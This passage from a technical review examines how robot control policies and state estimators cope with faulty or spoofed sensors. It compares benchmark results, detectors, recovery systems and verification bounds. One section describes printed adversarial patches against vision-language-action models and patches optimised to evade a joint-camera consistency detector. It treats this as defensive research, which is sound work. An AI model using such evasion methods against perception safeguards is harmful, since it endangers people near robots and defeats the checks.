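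The state mattered more on tasks that chain two or three steps. Without it, the model succeeded in 28.4% of attempts. With the last eight readings sent to the action generator, it succeeded in 39.0%. Eight copies of the current reading gave only 30.8%, so most of the benefit came from how the state had changed, which a single reading doesn't contain. (The "state" here included the position of the robot's wheeled base in the room, which is more than body sensing, and most comparisons rest on one training run.)

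### Why a policy may ignore the state or lean on it

These models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, in which the joint sensors and cameras agree, so training never penalises a model for relying on the wrong one.

Two features of current policies favour camera input over reported body state. The image and language parts of the network are pretrained on very large datasets, while the part that processes body state is trained from scratch. Most models also output relative commands, such as "1 cm forward", which a network can choose from the visible gap between the hand and a cup, without the coordinates of either.

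But a policy can also use the state as a shortcut. The state is only a few numbers, without the shadows and clutter of camera images, and demonstrations of the same task follow similar paths, so the hand's position is nearly enough to predict the next movement. A policy that relies on this may close its gripper on nothing and still move to the bowl as if it held the object. Zhao and colleagues cite studies that found this failure, and others in which the state input suppressed visual learning at transitions between phases of a movement.

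### Noise in the reported state

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of these dependencies. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm, in four suites of ten tasks. LIBERO-RIG keeps the same tasks but changes the robot's hardware and setup in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. The team ran nine models for 500 episodes per condition, 881,500 episodes in all.

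One of the eleven changes adds random noise to the hand position and orientation that the policy receives. The noise's standard deviation ranges from 2 mm and 0.5° to 5 cm and 8°. The controller, which is the software that turns each command into joint movements, still receives the true state.

At the middle level, 1 cm and 2°, the noise had practically no effect. Averaged over the eight models that ran all four suites, the success rate was 0.931, compared with 0.932 without any fault. Moving the scene camera 20° around the workspace, also a middle-level change, reduced it to 0.448. The harshest noise separated the models more clearly:

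| Model | Receives the state | Normal success | With noise of 5 cm and 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 0.969 | 0.968 |
| OFT-Plus | Yes | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| Cosmos Policy | Yes | 0.973 | 0.958 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 0.966 | 0.947 |
| π0 | Yes | 0.919 | 0.879 |
| X-VLA | Yes | 0.976 | 0.777 |
| MolmoAct | No | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| NORA | No | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| LingBot-VA (one suite only) | No | 0.950 | 0.972 |

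Three of the nine models never receive the body state as input, so the noise could not affect them, but two of the three are included in the pooled average. LingBot-VA, one of the models without this input, scored 0.022 higher in the noise condition. Cui and colleagues have not found the cause and don't interpret differences of that size, so little can be concluded from the small drops of the first four models. The pooled average at the harshest noise level works out to about 0.90, so the near-perfect tolerance in the headline figure applies to errors of about 1 cm.

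The team also compared each model's first action with and without the noise, when the images were still identical. The harshest noise changed π0.5's first action no more than random sampling does, and changed OpenVLA-OFT's by about 7% of a typical action. The state does reach these networks, but it has very little influence on their actions.

X-VLA is different because it commands the hand to go to an absolute position in the robot's coordinates instead of moving it by some amount. To compute that position, the network needs the hand's current position, which Cui and colleagues think it takes from the reported state. If so, an error in the reported state can shift the target. X-VLA still kept at least 90% of its normal success rate with 2 cm of noise, so most of the 0.199 loss came when the noise increased from 2 cm to 5 cm.

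X-VLA, which uses absolute commands, also did better when the team rotated the coordinate frame in which the arm executes commands, as happens when the calibration between camera and arm is wrong. It averaged 0.968 over the five levels, compared with 0.673 for OpenVLA-OFT. An absolute command gives the arm a fixed goal, so it can keep reducing the remaining distance, whereas small errors in the direction of relative commands can add up. X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and in how many actions it executes between observations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of absolute commands.

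### The same noise in the controller

Cui and colleagues then added the noise to the controller's own estimate of the hand's position. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on one suite, where its normal success rate is 0.970, and ran 100 episodes per noise level.

| Position noise | Only in the report to the policy | In the controller's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| 5 mm | 0.970 | 0.980 |
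| 1 cm | 0.972 | 0.890 |
| 2 cm | 0.960 | 0.470 |

Although the policy could do without an accurate report of the arm's state, the arm needed one to move accurately. On a real robot, a faulty joint sensor usually affects both the policy and the arm's movement, and the team says that its benchmark understates such a fault.

Random noise and constant bias may affect the controller quite differently. A relative command $d$ sets the goal at $\hat{x} + d$, where $\hat{x}$ is the controller's estimate of the hand's position. If the estimate is always off by the same offset $b$, then $b$ appears in both the goal and all later estimates and cancels, so the hand still moves by $d$. Fresh noise at every step doesn't cancel. With an absolute command, a constant offset shifts the hand's final position by the full $b$. The published controller test used only random noise and one model. Relative commands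 should therefore tolerate a constant position bias better than this test suggests, and absolute commands worse.

### A policy that depends on its body state

*PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) reports a very different result for a much smaller model, a policy with 0.68 million adjustable parameters on top of fixed image and language encoders. The policy's recurrent network gets no direct sensor input. It predicts the image features and joint readings, and the sensors can influence it only through the errors in those predictions.

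At every control step, the software takes the last 40 steps and adjusts the network's internal variables ten times to reduce

$$E = \sum_t \left[ \frac{\|v_t - \hat{v}_t\|^2}{\dim v} + \frac{\|q_t - \hat{q}_t\|^2}{\dim q} + C_t \right]$$

Here $v_t$ is the image features, $q_t$ is the joint angles and gripper state, and hats mark predictions. The term $C_t$ penalises internal variables for straying from the values the network predicts without sensor input. The method closely resembles a Kalman filter's correction, with the two prediction errors as innovations, but it finds the correction with an optimiser instead of multiplying the errors by a gain.

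Sawada and Kasahara replaced some of the readings in the policy's 40-step window with readings from an unrelated episode. Replacing a quarter of the joint readings lowered success by 5.71 and 4.41 percentage points on two LIBERO suites. On the third, Object, where the policy normally succeeds in about 90% of episodes, success fell by 49.74 points. Replacing half of the image features lowered success by less than five points on all three suites.

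On Object, the false joint readings lowered the policy's score about four times as much as switching off all sensor correction did. Without that correction, the policy just carried out the movement it expected for the instruction, and its score fell by only 12.17 points. Ignoring the joint readings alone lowered the score by 14.17 points.

The contrast with OpenVLA-OFT is partly due to architecture. In PredVLA, the same module outputs both the action and the predicted joint readings, so a correction towards false readings also changes the action. The images reach that module through a narrower connection and only every fourth step. In OpenVLA-OFT, the state is one token among many, and the network can learn to give it almost no weight.

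The kind of corruption differs too. In a simplified case, a program estimates a fixed position by averaging 40 readings, which minimises squared error. Independent noise of 5 cm in each reading typically shifts the average by 0.8 cm. If ten of the readings come from somewhere else and are all 40 cm off in the same direction, the average shifts by 10 cm. PredVLA's objective uses squared error and doesn't limit the effect of large deviations as Huber's loss would.

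The type of corruption can't be the whole explanation, because Cui and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT completely random and frozen state reports, and its success rate stayed at 0.970. PredVLA's tests did not include small random noise, so it is unclear how much of its loss came from the size of the errors. PredVLA's architecture alone doesn't explain the collapse either, since the same design lost only about five points on the other two suites. Sawada and Kasahara suggest that some manipulation tasks need a more accurate estimate of the robot's own state than others.

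### Ignoring a sensor and withstanding its failure

If false readings from a sensor don't reduce success, the policy can evidently do the task without that sensor under the tested conditions. LIBERO is a weak test of whether a policy needs its joint sensors, because a policy can mostly pass it from memory. PredVLA succeeded in 74% to 79% of episodes on the three short suites with no sensory correction, presumably because the objects start close to where they were in the demonstrations.

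A policy that always gives its reported body state little weight can score as well in a noise test as a policy that discounts only implausible readings, as a robust filter does. But the first policy gains little from accurate readings when the cameras fail. To tell the two apart, a tester has to remove the state altogether or corrupt it while the images are poor. If success stays the same without the state and collapses with bad images, the policy can't fall back on its state when the cameras fail.

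LIBERO-RIG changed only one thing per episode, so it did not test noisy state together with a displaced camera. Such combinations are a concern because the search could topple the walking robot in simulation only by combining disturbances. The results described so far for π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and PredVLA also come from simulation, where a researcher can corrupt the state reported to the policy without affecting the controller.

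### When the camera image is corrupted

Policies that give their body state little weight are, as expected, vulnerable to bad images. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026), Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues simulated camera faults such as electronic noise, water drops on the lens and missing lines. They tested π0.5 on the ten long LIBERO tasks, with and without a network that repairs the image first.

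| Fault | π0.5 alone | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% |
| Random pixel noise | 87% | 79% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% |

With half of the image lines missing, π0.5 succeeded in 2% of attempts, although its joint readings were still correct. PredVLA with all sensory correction switched off succeeded in 28% on the same ten tasks. The two studies used different test procedures, but the gap suggests that π0.5 did not fall back on its body state or on a remembered movement when the images became useless.

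The restoration network is a transformer that estimates the clean frame from a corrupted one. It trains on pairs of clean and artificially corrupted frames. The loss combines pixel differences, structural similarity and the output of a second network trained to distinguish restored frames from real ones. The restoration network adds 10 to 50 ms per frame, and the policy needs no retraining.

Image restoration made π0.5 perform worse under random pixel noise, which the policy had mostly tolerated by itself. It also lowered the success rate of a smaller model, SmolVLA, on clean images, from 43% to 33% on LIBERO and from 58% to 47% on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest turning on the restoration network only when corruption is detected.

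The large gains also come from favourable conditions. The team trained the restoration network on frames from the same tasks, with the same five kinds of corruption, that it later used in the test. The network has to fill in whatever a black square hides, and in a familiar task it usually does so correctly. In an unfamiliar scene, it might add a plausible object in the wrong place. The policy receives no indication of which parts of the image the network filled in.

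### Leaving out the state during training

Designers can also train a policy not to rely on its reported body state by randomly withholding that state during training. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *SLA* as they continue training π0.5, to make the policy use visual cues and keep it from memorising the demonstrated paths. Across eight real-world test conditions, their model averaged an 83.8% success rate, 24.0 percentage points higher than π0.5.

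The 24-point gain can't be attributed to leaving out the state alone, because Li and colleagues also trained on a large collection of robot data and aligned the image features with those of a separate 3D vision network. The eight conditions tested abilities such as two-armed coordination and following instructions, and none involved false joint readings.

Withholding the state during training prepares a policy for missing readings, but not necessarily for false ones. The training could still be useful if the robot also had an alarm for false readings, because it could then withhold a suspect state from the policy and rely on its cameras. The small difference that Zhao and colleagues found on short tasks suggests that this would reduce performance only slightly on such tasks, though it would reduce it more on longer ones.

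### Checking the camera against the joints

Joint sensors can also expose a false camera image, even when the policy itself makes little use of them. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) presents a defence against printed patches that disrupt many tasks at once. A patch developed on a public model often still works on private versions derived from that model. Wang and colleagues found that the patches they examined distort how the network represents the robot. Some create the features of a second, nonexistent arm, while others suppress those of the real one.

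The defence first computes where the arm should appear. It combines the joint angles with the known shape of the arm and projects the result into the image through the calibrated camera. It then computes where the network's features place the arm. From clean images, the designers fit one Gaussian distribution to features of the robot and another to features of the background. Each image region gets a score for how much better it fits the robot distribution, and the scores become weights $\pi_k$ that add up to 1. The inconsistency is

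$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, r_k^2}$$

where $r_k$ is the distance from region $k$ to the nearest point of the expected arm. If a patch attracts 10% of the weight and lies 100 pixels from the arm, and the rest of the weight lies on the arm, $D$ is about 32 pixels. $D$ works like an innovation. When it exceeds a threshold, the software finds the regions outside the expected arm that contribute most and hides them from the image encoder, a few at a time, until $D$ is low enough or it reaches a preset limit.

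In simulation, the team compared the consistency check with five detectors that use only the image. They measured the probability that a detector scores an attacked frame higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the attack added a picture of a second robot arm, the image-only detectors reached between 0.50 and 0.78 on the model OpenVLA, and the consistency check reached 0.97. The added arm looks natural, so only its position is suspicious. The check's advantage was smaller against the optimised patches, and on π0 one image-only detector did slightly better.

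Detection also helped the robot finish its task. The attacks reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10%, and the defence brought it back to between 40% and 75%, depending on the suite and the attack. Without an attack, OpenVLA succeeds in 53% to 78% of episodes, and the defence changed this rate by at most three percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also optimised patches to keep $D$ low. The better a patch evaded detection, the less it disturbed the robot, until its effect was no greater than that of random noise. They tested only one type of attack on one model and one suite, so a better search might still find a patch that evades detection and disturbs the robot more than noise does.

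In a later test of the defence, a real arm had to put a toy duck into a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence, which detected the attack every time. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one task and one type of patch.

The check can't detect a patch that changes how the network perceives the duck but not the arm, and it assumes the joint readings are accurate. If a joint sensor were wrong, the expected outline would move away from the real arm. The software would then detect robot features outside that outline, treat them as an attack and could hide the real arm from the policy. With this defence, even a policy that doesn't use its reported state would depend on it.

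## How can an agent find the bad sensor, recover and stay safe meanwhile?

A residual test raises an alarm when some readings don't fit the estimate, but the alarm rarely identifies the sensor that produced them. The agent has to decide which sensor to stop using and how to replace the information it loses. Meanwhile, it needs actions that are safe even if it has misidentified the bad sensor. A wheeled robot may be able to stop during this time, but a drone in the air has to keep flying.

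### Working out which sensor to blame

Fusion makes it hard to assign blame because each part of the estimate usually depends on several sensors. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, use this dependence as evidence. Their method, LASE-AD, keeps a probability for each sensor that it is under attack. They tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a wheel encoder, an external camera and an IMU. The software computes the cart's position from the encoder and the camera, and its speed from the encoder and the IMU. An anomaly detector has a separate alarm for each quantity. (The system also estimates the pole's angle and rate of turning, which the example below leaves out.)

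LASE-AD treats a quantity as corrupted if any sensor contributing to it is false. The detector's false-alarm rate is under 5%, and Andersson and Dán assume it misses 30% of corrupted quantities. Suppose each sensor starts with a 10% probability of being false, and both the position alarm and the speed alarm go off.

If the encoder is false, both quantities are corrupted, and the chance of two alarms is 0.7², or 0.49. If the encoder is accurate, each alarm needs its own explanation. The position alarm could come from a false camera or be a false alarm, which has a total probability of 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115. The same figure applies to the speed alarm and the IMU, so the chance of two alarms is 0.115², or 0.0132. Bayes' rule then gives

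$$P(\text{encoder false} \mid \text{both alarms}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.49}{0.1 \times 0.49 + 0.9 \times 0.0132} = 0.80$$

The same calculation for the other sensors, and for a case where only the position alarm goes off, gives these probabilities:

| Alarms | Encoder false | Camera false | IMU false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Position and speed | 80% | 20% | 20% |
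| Position only | 19% | 51% | 5% |

A second pair of alarms raises the encoder's probability to 98% and leaves the other two at about 21%. LASE-AD switches off sensors it no longer treats as reliable, then re-runs the filter without them on a short store of past readings. This removes recent errors those sensors caused.

The published update has no term for an attack starting or ending, which could make it slow to react. In the simplest case of one sensor and one alarm, each step without an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32, and each alarm multiplies them by 14. The simulation runs 200 steps a second, so after three seconds without an alarm, it would take more than 260 alarms in a row to return the odds to their starting value. Andersson and Dán report that the method identified attacked sensors rapidly, so their software presumably stops the probability from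 getting too small.

The calculation also assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent. If one spoofing signal reaches three satellite receivers, this assumption is wrong, and the method would underestimate the chance that all three readings are false.

### A push that separates the suspects

If only the position alarm goes off, there is a 51% chance that the camera's readings are false, which is too close to even for a confident decision. An agent using passive inference can only wait for more alarms, but LASE-AD can also move the cart so that the two explanations predict different readings.

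It computes one state estimate with all sensors, $\hat{x}^0$, and one without the suspect, $\hat{x}^1$. If the motion follows $x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + g(x_t)\,u_t$, where $u_t$ is the push on the cart, the two predictions for the next step differ by

$$f(\hat{x}^0) - f(\hat{x}^1) + \left[g(\hat{x}^0) - g(\hat{x}^1)\right] u_t$$

The software chooses the push that makes this difference largest relative to the expected noise, provided the predicted state is safe under both estimates. If the suspected sensor is accurate, the estimates nearly coincide and the next reading hardly changes the probability that it is faulty. If the sensor has been giving false readings for some time, it has pulled $\hat{x}^0$ away from $\hat{x}^1$, and the next reading helps distinguish the two explanations.

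A push only provides information if its effect depends on the state. A push on the cart turns an upright pole slightly more than a leaning one, so it can help reveal a false angle. A push can't help the delivery robot whose receiver reads 20 m too far along the street, because the motors would move the robot by the same amount from either position. Test movements may also be large. The squared difference is a convex function of $u_t$, so with a single motor the best push is always at one of the limits set by the motor and the safety condition.

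Andersson and Dán justify probing at intermediate probabilities with a simplified problem, in which an agent incurs an extra penalty for using a more accurate sensor. They prove that the optimal policy uses the better sensor at least whenever its immediate benefit exceeds the extra penalty. The choice of sensor has no other effects in that problem, whereas a probing push also disturbs the cart.

Each attack was run 50 times. The five alternatives included three versions of WoLF, the robust filter that gives surprising readings less weight, and a filter that ignored all sensors after an alarm. All five let the pole fall in every run of the longer attacks, even though the filter that ignored all sensors was told when the attack ended. LASE-AD failed significantly less often, and its probing version did better than its passive one, especially when several sensors were attacked. In one test,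 the encoder and the IMU each gave false readings for three seconds, with two seconds of overlap during which only the camera was accurate. After the encoder attack ended, the passive version kept treating the encoder as suspect because the false IMU readings could also explain the alarms. The probing version cleared the encoder sooner.

The test used one simulated machine and constant offsets. Andersson and Dán chose the range for probing, 0.50 to 0.59, by optimising against simulated attacks of fixed size. When they optimised on clean data instead, the range was so narrow that the software never probed. The added benefit of probing therefore depends on knowing roughly what the attacks will be like in advance.

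### Detectors that learn only from clean readings

Nobody can record examples of every possible attack, so many anomaly detectors learn only what normal readings look like. In a common design, one network learns to compress a sequence of readings and another learns to reconstruct it. The networks reconstruct a sequence poorly if it is unlike the training data, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm.

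*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) points out a basic weakness of this design. A vehicle can follow many normal paths, and if an attacker replaces the readings from one with readings from another, the detector finds nothing unusual. The resulting error can be as large as the distance between the two paths.

One remedy is to check whether the readings fit the path the vehicle has followed so far. A random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees, predicts the next reading of a typical sensor from earlier readings that passed the checks. The software rejects a sensor if the gap between its reading and this prediction is larger than 99.9% of the gaps in the clean data.

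In one simulation, a random forest estimated the state of a vehicle with 50 position sensors, up to 40 of which gave false readings taken from other paths on the same map. Its estimate was as accurate, to three significant digits, as one from an ideal estimator that knew which sensors were false. This is consistent with the theorem that no estimator can guarantee the right state once half of its sensors are corrupted, because the theorem treats the starting state as unknown, while the random forest starts from trusted history. The attack was also uncoordinated, because each false sensor followed a different path chosen at random.

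An attacker who knows the check can place false readings just inside its limit. For Gaussian noise, the limit is about 3.3 standard deviations. If 40 of the 50 sensors read that much too high, the average of all 50 moves by about 2.6 standard deviations, compared with a typical error of 0.14 for 50 accurate sensors. Fang and colleagues therefore add a second check, which divides the allowed range into narrow bins and limits how many sensors may fall into each. Accurate readings rarely cluster near the limit, so the second check removes most of the false ones there. They report that this greatly reduces the worst possible damage when many sensors are false, with only a slight loss when there is no attack. However, they calculate the worst attack for only one time step. Readings that pass also affect the next prediction, so small shifts could still add up.

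A learned detector can also examine a filter's innovations instead of the raw readings. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents QUADFormer, which feeds sequences of innovations to a transformer. Its training is semi-supervised, meaning that only some of the data are labelled. QUADFormer's F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most attacks and most of its alarms are real, was 0.91 to 0.94. Three statistical tests, including a cumulative-sum test, scored 0.62 to 0.76, and three other learned detectors scored 0.72 to 0.87.

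About one in ten of QUADFormer's alarms was false, but that share depends on how many attacks the test data contain. On an ordinary flight without an attack, every alarm is false, so an operator would need to know how many false alarms occur per hour, which an F1 score doesn't show.

After an alarm, the drone stops using GPS and relies on its stereo camera and IMU until the GPS is secure again. Wang, Yang and colleagues say GPS is essential for correcting drift on long flights, but they don't report how long the drone can navigate without it.

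### Rebuilding the state from trusted history

If no other sensor measures the lost quantity, the agent can predict it from its last trustworthy state. DeLorean, a recovery system for drones and ground robots, does this only for the sensors it identifies as corrupted and keeps using the rest. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes DeLorean and compares it with an earlier method that discards all sensors after an alarm. In one test of the earlier method, an attack on two of a drone's five sensor types made the drone climb to 18 m instead of 10 m and land 15 m from its target.

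DeLorean stores its state estimates in consecutive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. When a separate detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current window and goes back to the previous one. It then runs a motion model forward from the last trusted state to the present, using the recorded motor commands. The model's estimates replace the quantities measured by the sensors judged to be corrupted, and a recovery controller steers the vehicle.

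The software finds the bad sensor by computing how much each quantity changes between time steps. If two successive changes both exceed a threshold learned from clean missions, it flags the sensor that measures that quantity. This identified the attacked sensors in 95% of simulated cases. With wind but no attack, it wrongly flagged a sensor in one of 20 simulated missions, while the rate on real vehicles was 2% to 6%.

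For one of the real drones, the position thresholds are between 3.4 m and 5.2 m. A drift of half a metre per step in the satellite position would stay well below them, so it is unclear how the diagnosis could identify the receiver in a slow attack, even if the separate detector eventually raised an alarm.

Dash and colleagues counted a mission as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling. The table shows success rates by the number of sensor types under attack.

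| Sensor types attacked | Discarding all sensors, simulated | DeLorean, simulated | DeLorean, four real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% | 80–90% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 80% |

When all five sensor types are attacked, DeLorean has none left to keep, and the two methods perform equally. The diagnosis therefore helps only when some sensors are still accurate.

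The attacks were less severe than one might expect from the number of sensors. Dash and colleagues added the false values in software, and each attack had a range of at most 200 m, so the vehicle could fly out of it. In the recovery they describe in detail, the two attacks lasted 25 and 20 seconds. Attacks this short provide little evidence of how well recovery would work during several minutes of flight without a trustworthy position.

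Drift limits how long an agent can rely on prediction alone. If the motion model is wrong by 0.05 m/s², the predicted position is off by 10 m after 20 seconds. The prediction may also have to cover a whole window before recovery begins, because the last trusted state can be that old when the alarm sounds. Drift also makes it harder to use the sensor again after the attack. If the prediction has drifted by 16 m, a working satellite receiver will disagree with it by 16 m and look as if it is still under attack.

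The stored history can be corrupted too. Dash and colleagues made the windows long enough to cover their detector's longest delay in detecting a hidden attack, but an attack can begin near the end of one window and trigger the alarm in the next. The reconstruction then starts from the last state of the earlier window, which is already false. Something like this probably happened in one of their simulations, where an attack began at 10 seconds and triggered the alarm at 25 seconds. By then the attack had shifted the drone by 3.28 m, and DeLorean had recorded the corrupted states as trustworthy. The drone still recovered, because the error was small compared with the 10 m allowed in the test.

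### A policy trained to recover

A reconstructed state may be accurate enough to prevent a crash but not to steer safely between buildings. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that takes over after an alarm and follows the mission's rules, such as staying above a minimum altitude, within a boundary and 5 m from obstacles. The policy receives the state that DeLorean's method reconstructs and outputs a movement in one of six directions.

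The reward for each rule comes from a formula about the vehicle's path and changes with the margin by which the vehicle meets or breaks the rule. The reward for distance from an obstacle is 1 beyond 5 m and becomes increasingly negative as the vehicle gets closer. Without any attack, policies trained on this graded reward broke no rules, while policies rewarded only for whether they met each rule broke a rule in about 25% of missions.

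The second phase of training adds an opponent that chooses when and how strongly to falsify a sensor, and earns a reward when the policy fails. A falsified satellite receiver reading can be off by up to 50 m, and training against the full range of such errors on every sensor would take too long. So reconstruction first reduces the errors to a small range, and the policy trains on what remains. The policy broke rules in 13.5% of cases when trained with reconstruction and 67.9% when trained without it.

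SpecGuard recovered 92.1% of simulated vehicles from obvious attacks and 90.4% from slow, hidden ones. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle came within 5 m of its final waypoint, and even the failed recoveries involved no collisions. In tests of 20 missions each, a real drone recovered in 90% of missions and a real ground robot in all of them. Most of the attacks described in detail lasted 10 to 15 seconds.

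In the same tests, DeLorean succeeded only about 46% of the time. The success criterion was stricter than in the original tests, and the simulated surroundings included obstacles, which the original tests did not. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman may also have tested a weaker version of DeLorean. They write that it relies on the vehicle's normal controller, whereas the original version used a special one for recovery. When they separately combined DeLorean's reconstruction with the normal controller, it succeeded in 45.8% of missions, almost the same rate. The result at least shows that reconstructing the state is not enough by itself, and that a success rate from one set of missions may not apply to another.

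Any policy trained against simulated attacks may have adapted to the attacks its designers thought of. SpecGuard's tests added constant, rising or falling offsets to one sensor at a time. When two sensors gave false readings at once, it broke rules in 24% of cases. Changing the surroundings had less effect. A policy trained in suburbs broke rules in 14% of cases among high-rise buildings, and one trained among high-rise buildings broke them in 12% of cases in suburbs. These figures exclude attacks that the detector misses, because SpecGuard takes control only after an alarm.

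### Switching to an estimator that does without the sensor

A designer can prepare for the loss of a sensor by training a second estimator that never uses it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *RENet* for the four-legged Unitree Go1. One estimator combines depth images with readings from the robot's body, and the other uses body readings alone. The team trained both together with a single walking policy, which always receives one estimator's output and zeros in place of the other's. On stairs and uneven ground, training alternated between the two estimators, so the policy learned to walk with either.

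A separate network decides when to stop trusting the camera. It compresses and reconstructs the last two depth images, and a large reconstruction error marks them as unfamiliar. The threshold can simply be the largest error that occurred in simulation. To prevent constant switching, the software smooths the decision:

$$P_t = 0.9\,P_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat{P}_t$$

Here $\hat{P}_t$ is 1 if the current images pass the test and 0 if they don't, and the robot uses vision while $P_t$ is above 0.5. If $P_t$ starts at 1, seven bad images in a row lower it to 0.48. The estimators run ten times a second, so the robot stops using vision after 0.7 seconds, during which it covers 0.7 m if it walks at 1 m/s. If $P_t$ has fallen to 0, seven good images in a row bring it back above 0.5, and the robot uses vision again.

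The estimator that uses only the body's sensors has no drifting map to maintain, so nothing in the design limits how long the robot can walk with it, but the robot can't see ahead. Zhang, Qian and colleagues always trained with vision on gaps and high platforms, because the body's sensors can't detect them before the robot arrives. The switch therefore keeps the robot upright on stairs and rough ground but doesn't protect it from gaps. The team tested the switch outdoors on the real robot, where the main problem is images degraded by obstructions such as tall grass. A false depth image that looks like a familiar scene would pass the reconstruction test, just as a false but normal-looking path passes the detectors that Fang and colleagues examined.

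An agent with a world model can check its observations without a second estimator. It can compare each new observation with its prediction and, if the difference is too great, skip the observation and continue from the prediction. In a recurrent state-space model, the divergence between prior and posterior can measure how surprising an observation is. For the random-walk filter, rejecting observations with a divergence above 2.35 is the same as rejecting innovations beyond three standard deviations.

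Surprise-based rejection therefore has the same difficulty with real changes as that filter, which accepted a real jump only once its uncertainty had grown. A world model that follows a single simulated path may not become less certain, so it might keep rejecting correct images for as long as its simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. A designer could run several simulated paths and use their spread to measure uncertainty, or force the agent to accept an observation after some time. But an attacker who knew the time limit could wait until it expired.

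### Acting on a set of possible states

With any of these recovery methods, the agent still acts on a single estimate that may be wrong. A set-valued estimate, like the one the pessimistic agent built from a known maximum sensor error, instead gives a set of possible states, and each action has to be safe in all of them. A neural network doesn't come with a known maximum error, so designers have to get one from data or by analyzing the network.

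A method for legged robots from March 2026 replaces the Gaussian error that a learned estimator reports with a set that covers the true value. Conformal prediction is a common way to choose the size of such a set. The designer runs the network on recordings that weren't used in training and measures its error in each against the true state. With 99 such errors, the 95th smallest becomes the size of the set. A new error of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to these, so the set contains the true value with at least 95% probability. This holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian or the network is inaccurate.

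The important condition is that the new error is of the same kind as those in the calibration data. The velocity estimator GAIT, for example, had a typical error of 0.105 m/s in the familiar trot and 0.363 m/s when the robot jumped with all four legs at once. Suppose these are standard deviations of Gaussian errors along one axis. A set calibrated on the trot to cover 95% of errors would extend 0.21 m/s either way and would cover only about 43% of errors during the jumps. The designer could include jumps in the calibration data, but an attacker can always choose a kind of error that the data don't contain.

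Even for familiar data, 95% is an average. Successive errors are often related, so the 5% of misses may cluster in a single difficult stretch. A designer who wants a guarantee for a whole run must calibrate on the largest error in each run, which needs many more recordings and produces a larger set.

The guarantee also makes the robot more cautious. If velocity may be wrong by up to 0.21 m/s and nothing else measures position, the set of possible positions grows by 0.21 m per second on each side. A 0.4 m wide robot that starts in the middle of a 3 m wide corridor has 1.3 m of space on each side, so after about six seconds it can no longer guarantee that it will avoid the walls. It then has to stop or find another source of position, even though its actual error is probably much smaller. This problem is worse when errors vary widely in size, as they do for the car-radar filter, because a set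 large enough for the largest errors makes the robot far too cautious the rest of the time.

### Bounding a perception network by verification

The other way to get a set is to calculate all the outputs a network could give for inputs in some range. GUARDIAN uses formal verification to bound the error of a perception network and restricts the controls accordingly. This approach suits attacks that add limited noise to pixels, because no calibration data can represent every way to alter an image slightly.

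A tiny network shows how the calculation works. It estimates the distance to an obstacle, in metres, as

$$d = 3\max(0, a) - 2\max(0, b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two values computed from the image. The camera gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, so the estimate is 1.1 m. If an attacker could have shifted each value by up to 0.1, then $a$ was between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible output is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m and the largest is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6 m. No image within the allowed range can give a distance outside these limits. For a deep network, software carries such ranges forward from layer to layer.

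The controller then has to be safe at the shortest distance in the range. A robot that can brake at 1 m/s² needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$. It could approach at 1.48 m/s from 1.1 m away, but only at 1.10 m/s from 0.6 m, so the guarantee lowers its maximum approach speed by about a quarter.

Part of that slowdown may be unnecessary. Suppose both values depend on the brightness of the same pixel, $p$, with $a = p + 0.3$ and $b = p$. They then rise and fall together, and the distance is $p + 0.9$, which can vary only between 1.0 m and 1.2 m. The robot could safely have driven at 1.41 m/s. The simple calculation gave a wider range because it treated $a$ and $b$ as if an attacker could shift them separately. More exact verification can recover much of the lost speed, but it takes more computation, and a moving robot needs an answer for every image.

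A bound of this kind shows how much a limited change to the image can move the output. It doesn't show that the output was right for the unaltered image, so the controller also needs a limit on the network's ordinary error, which usually has to come from data. The bound doesn't cover larger changes, such as a printed patch or a pedestrian edited out of the image, because they move pixel values far outside the small range it assumes. Widening that range to include every such image would loosen the bound so much that it would allow almost any distance.

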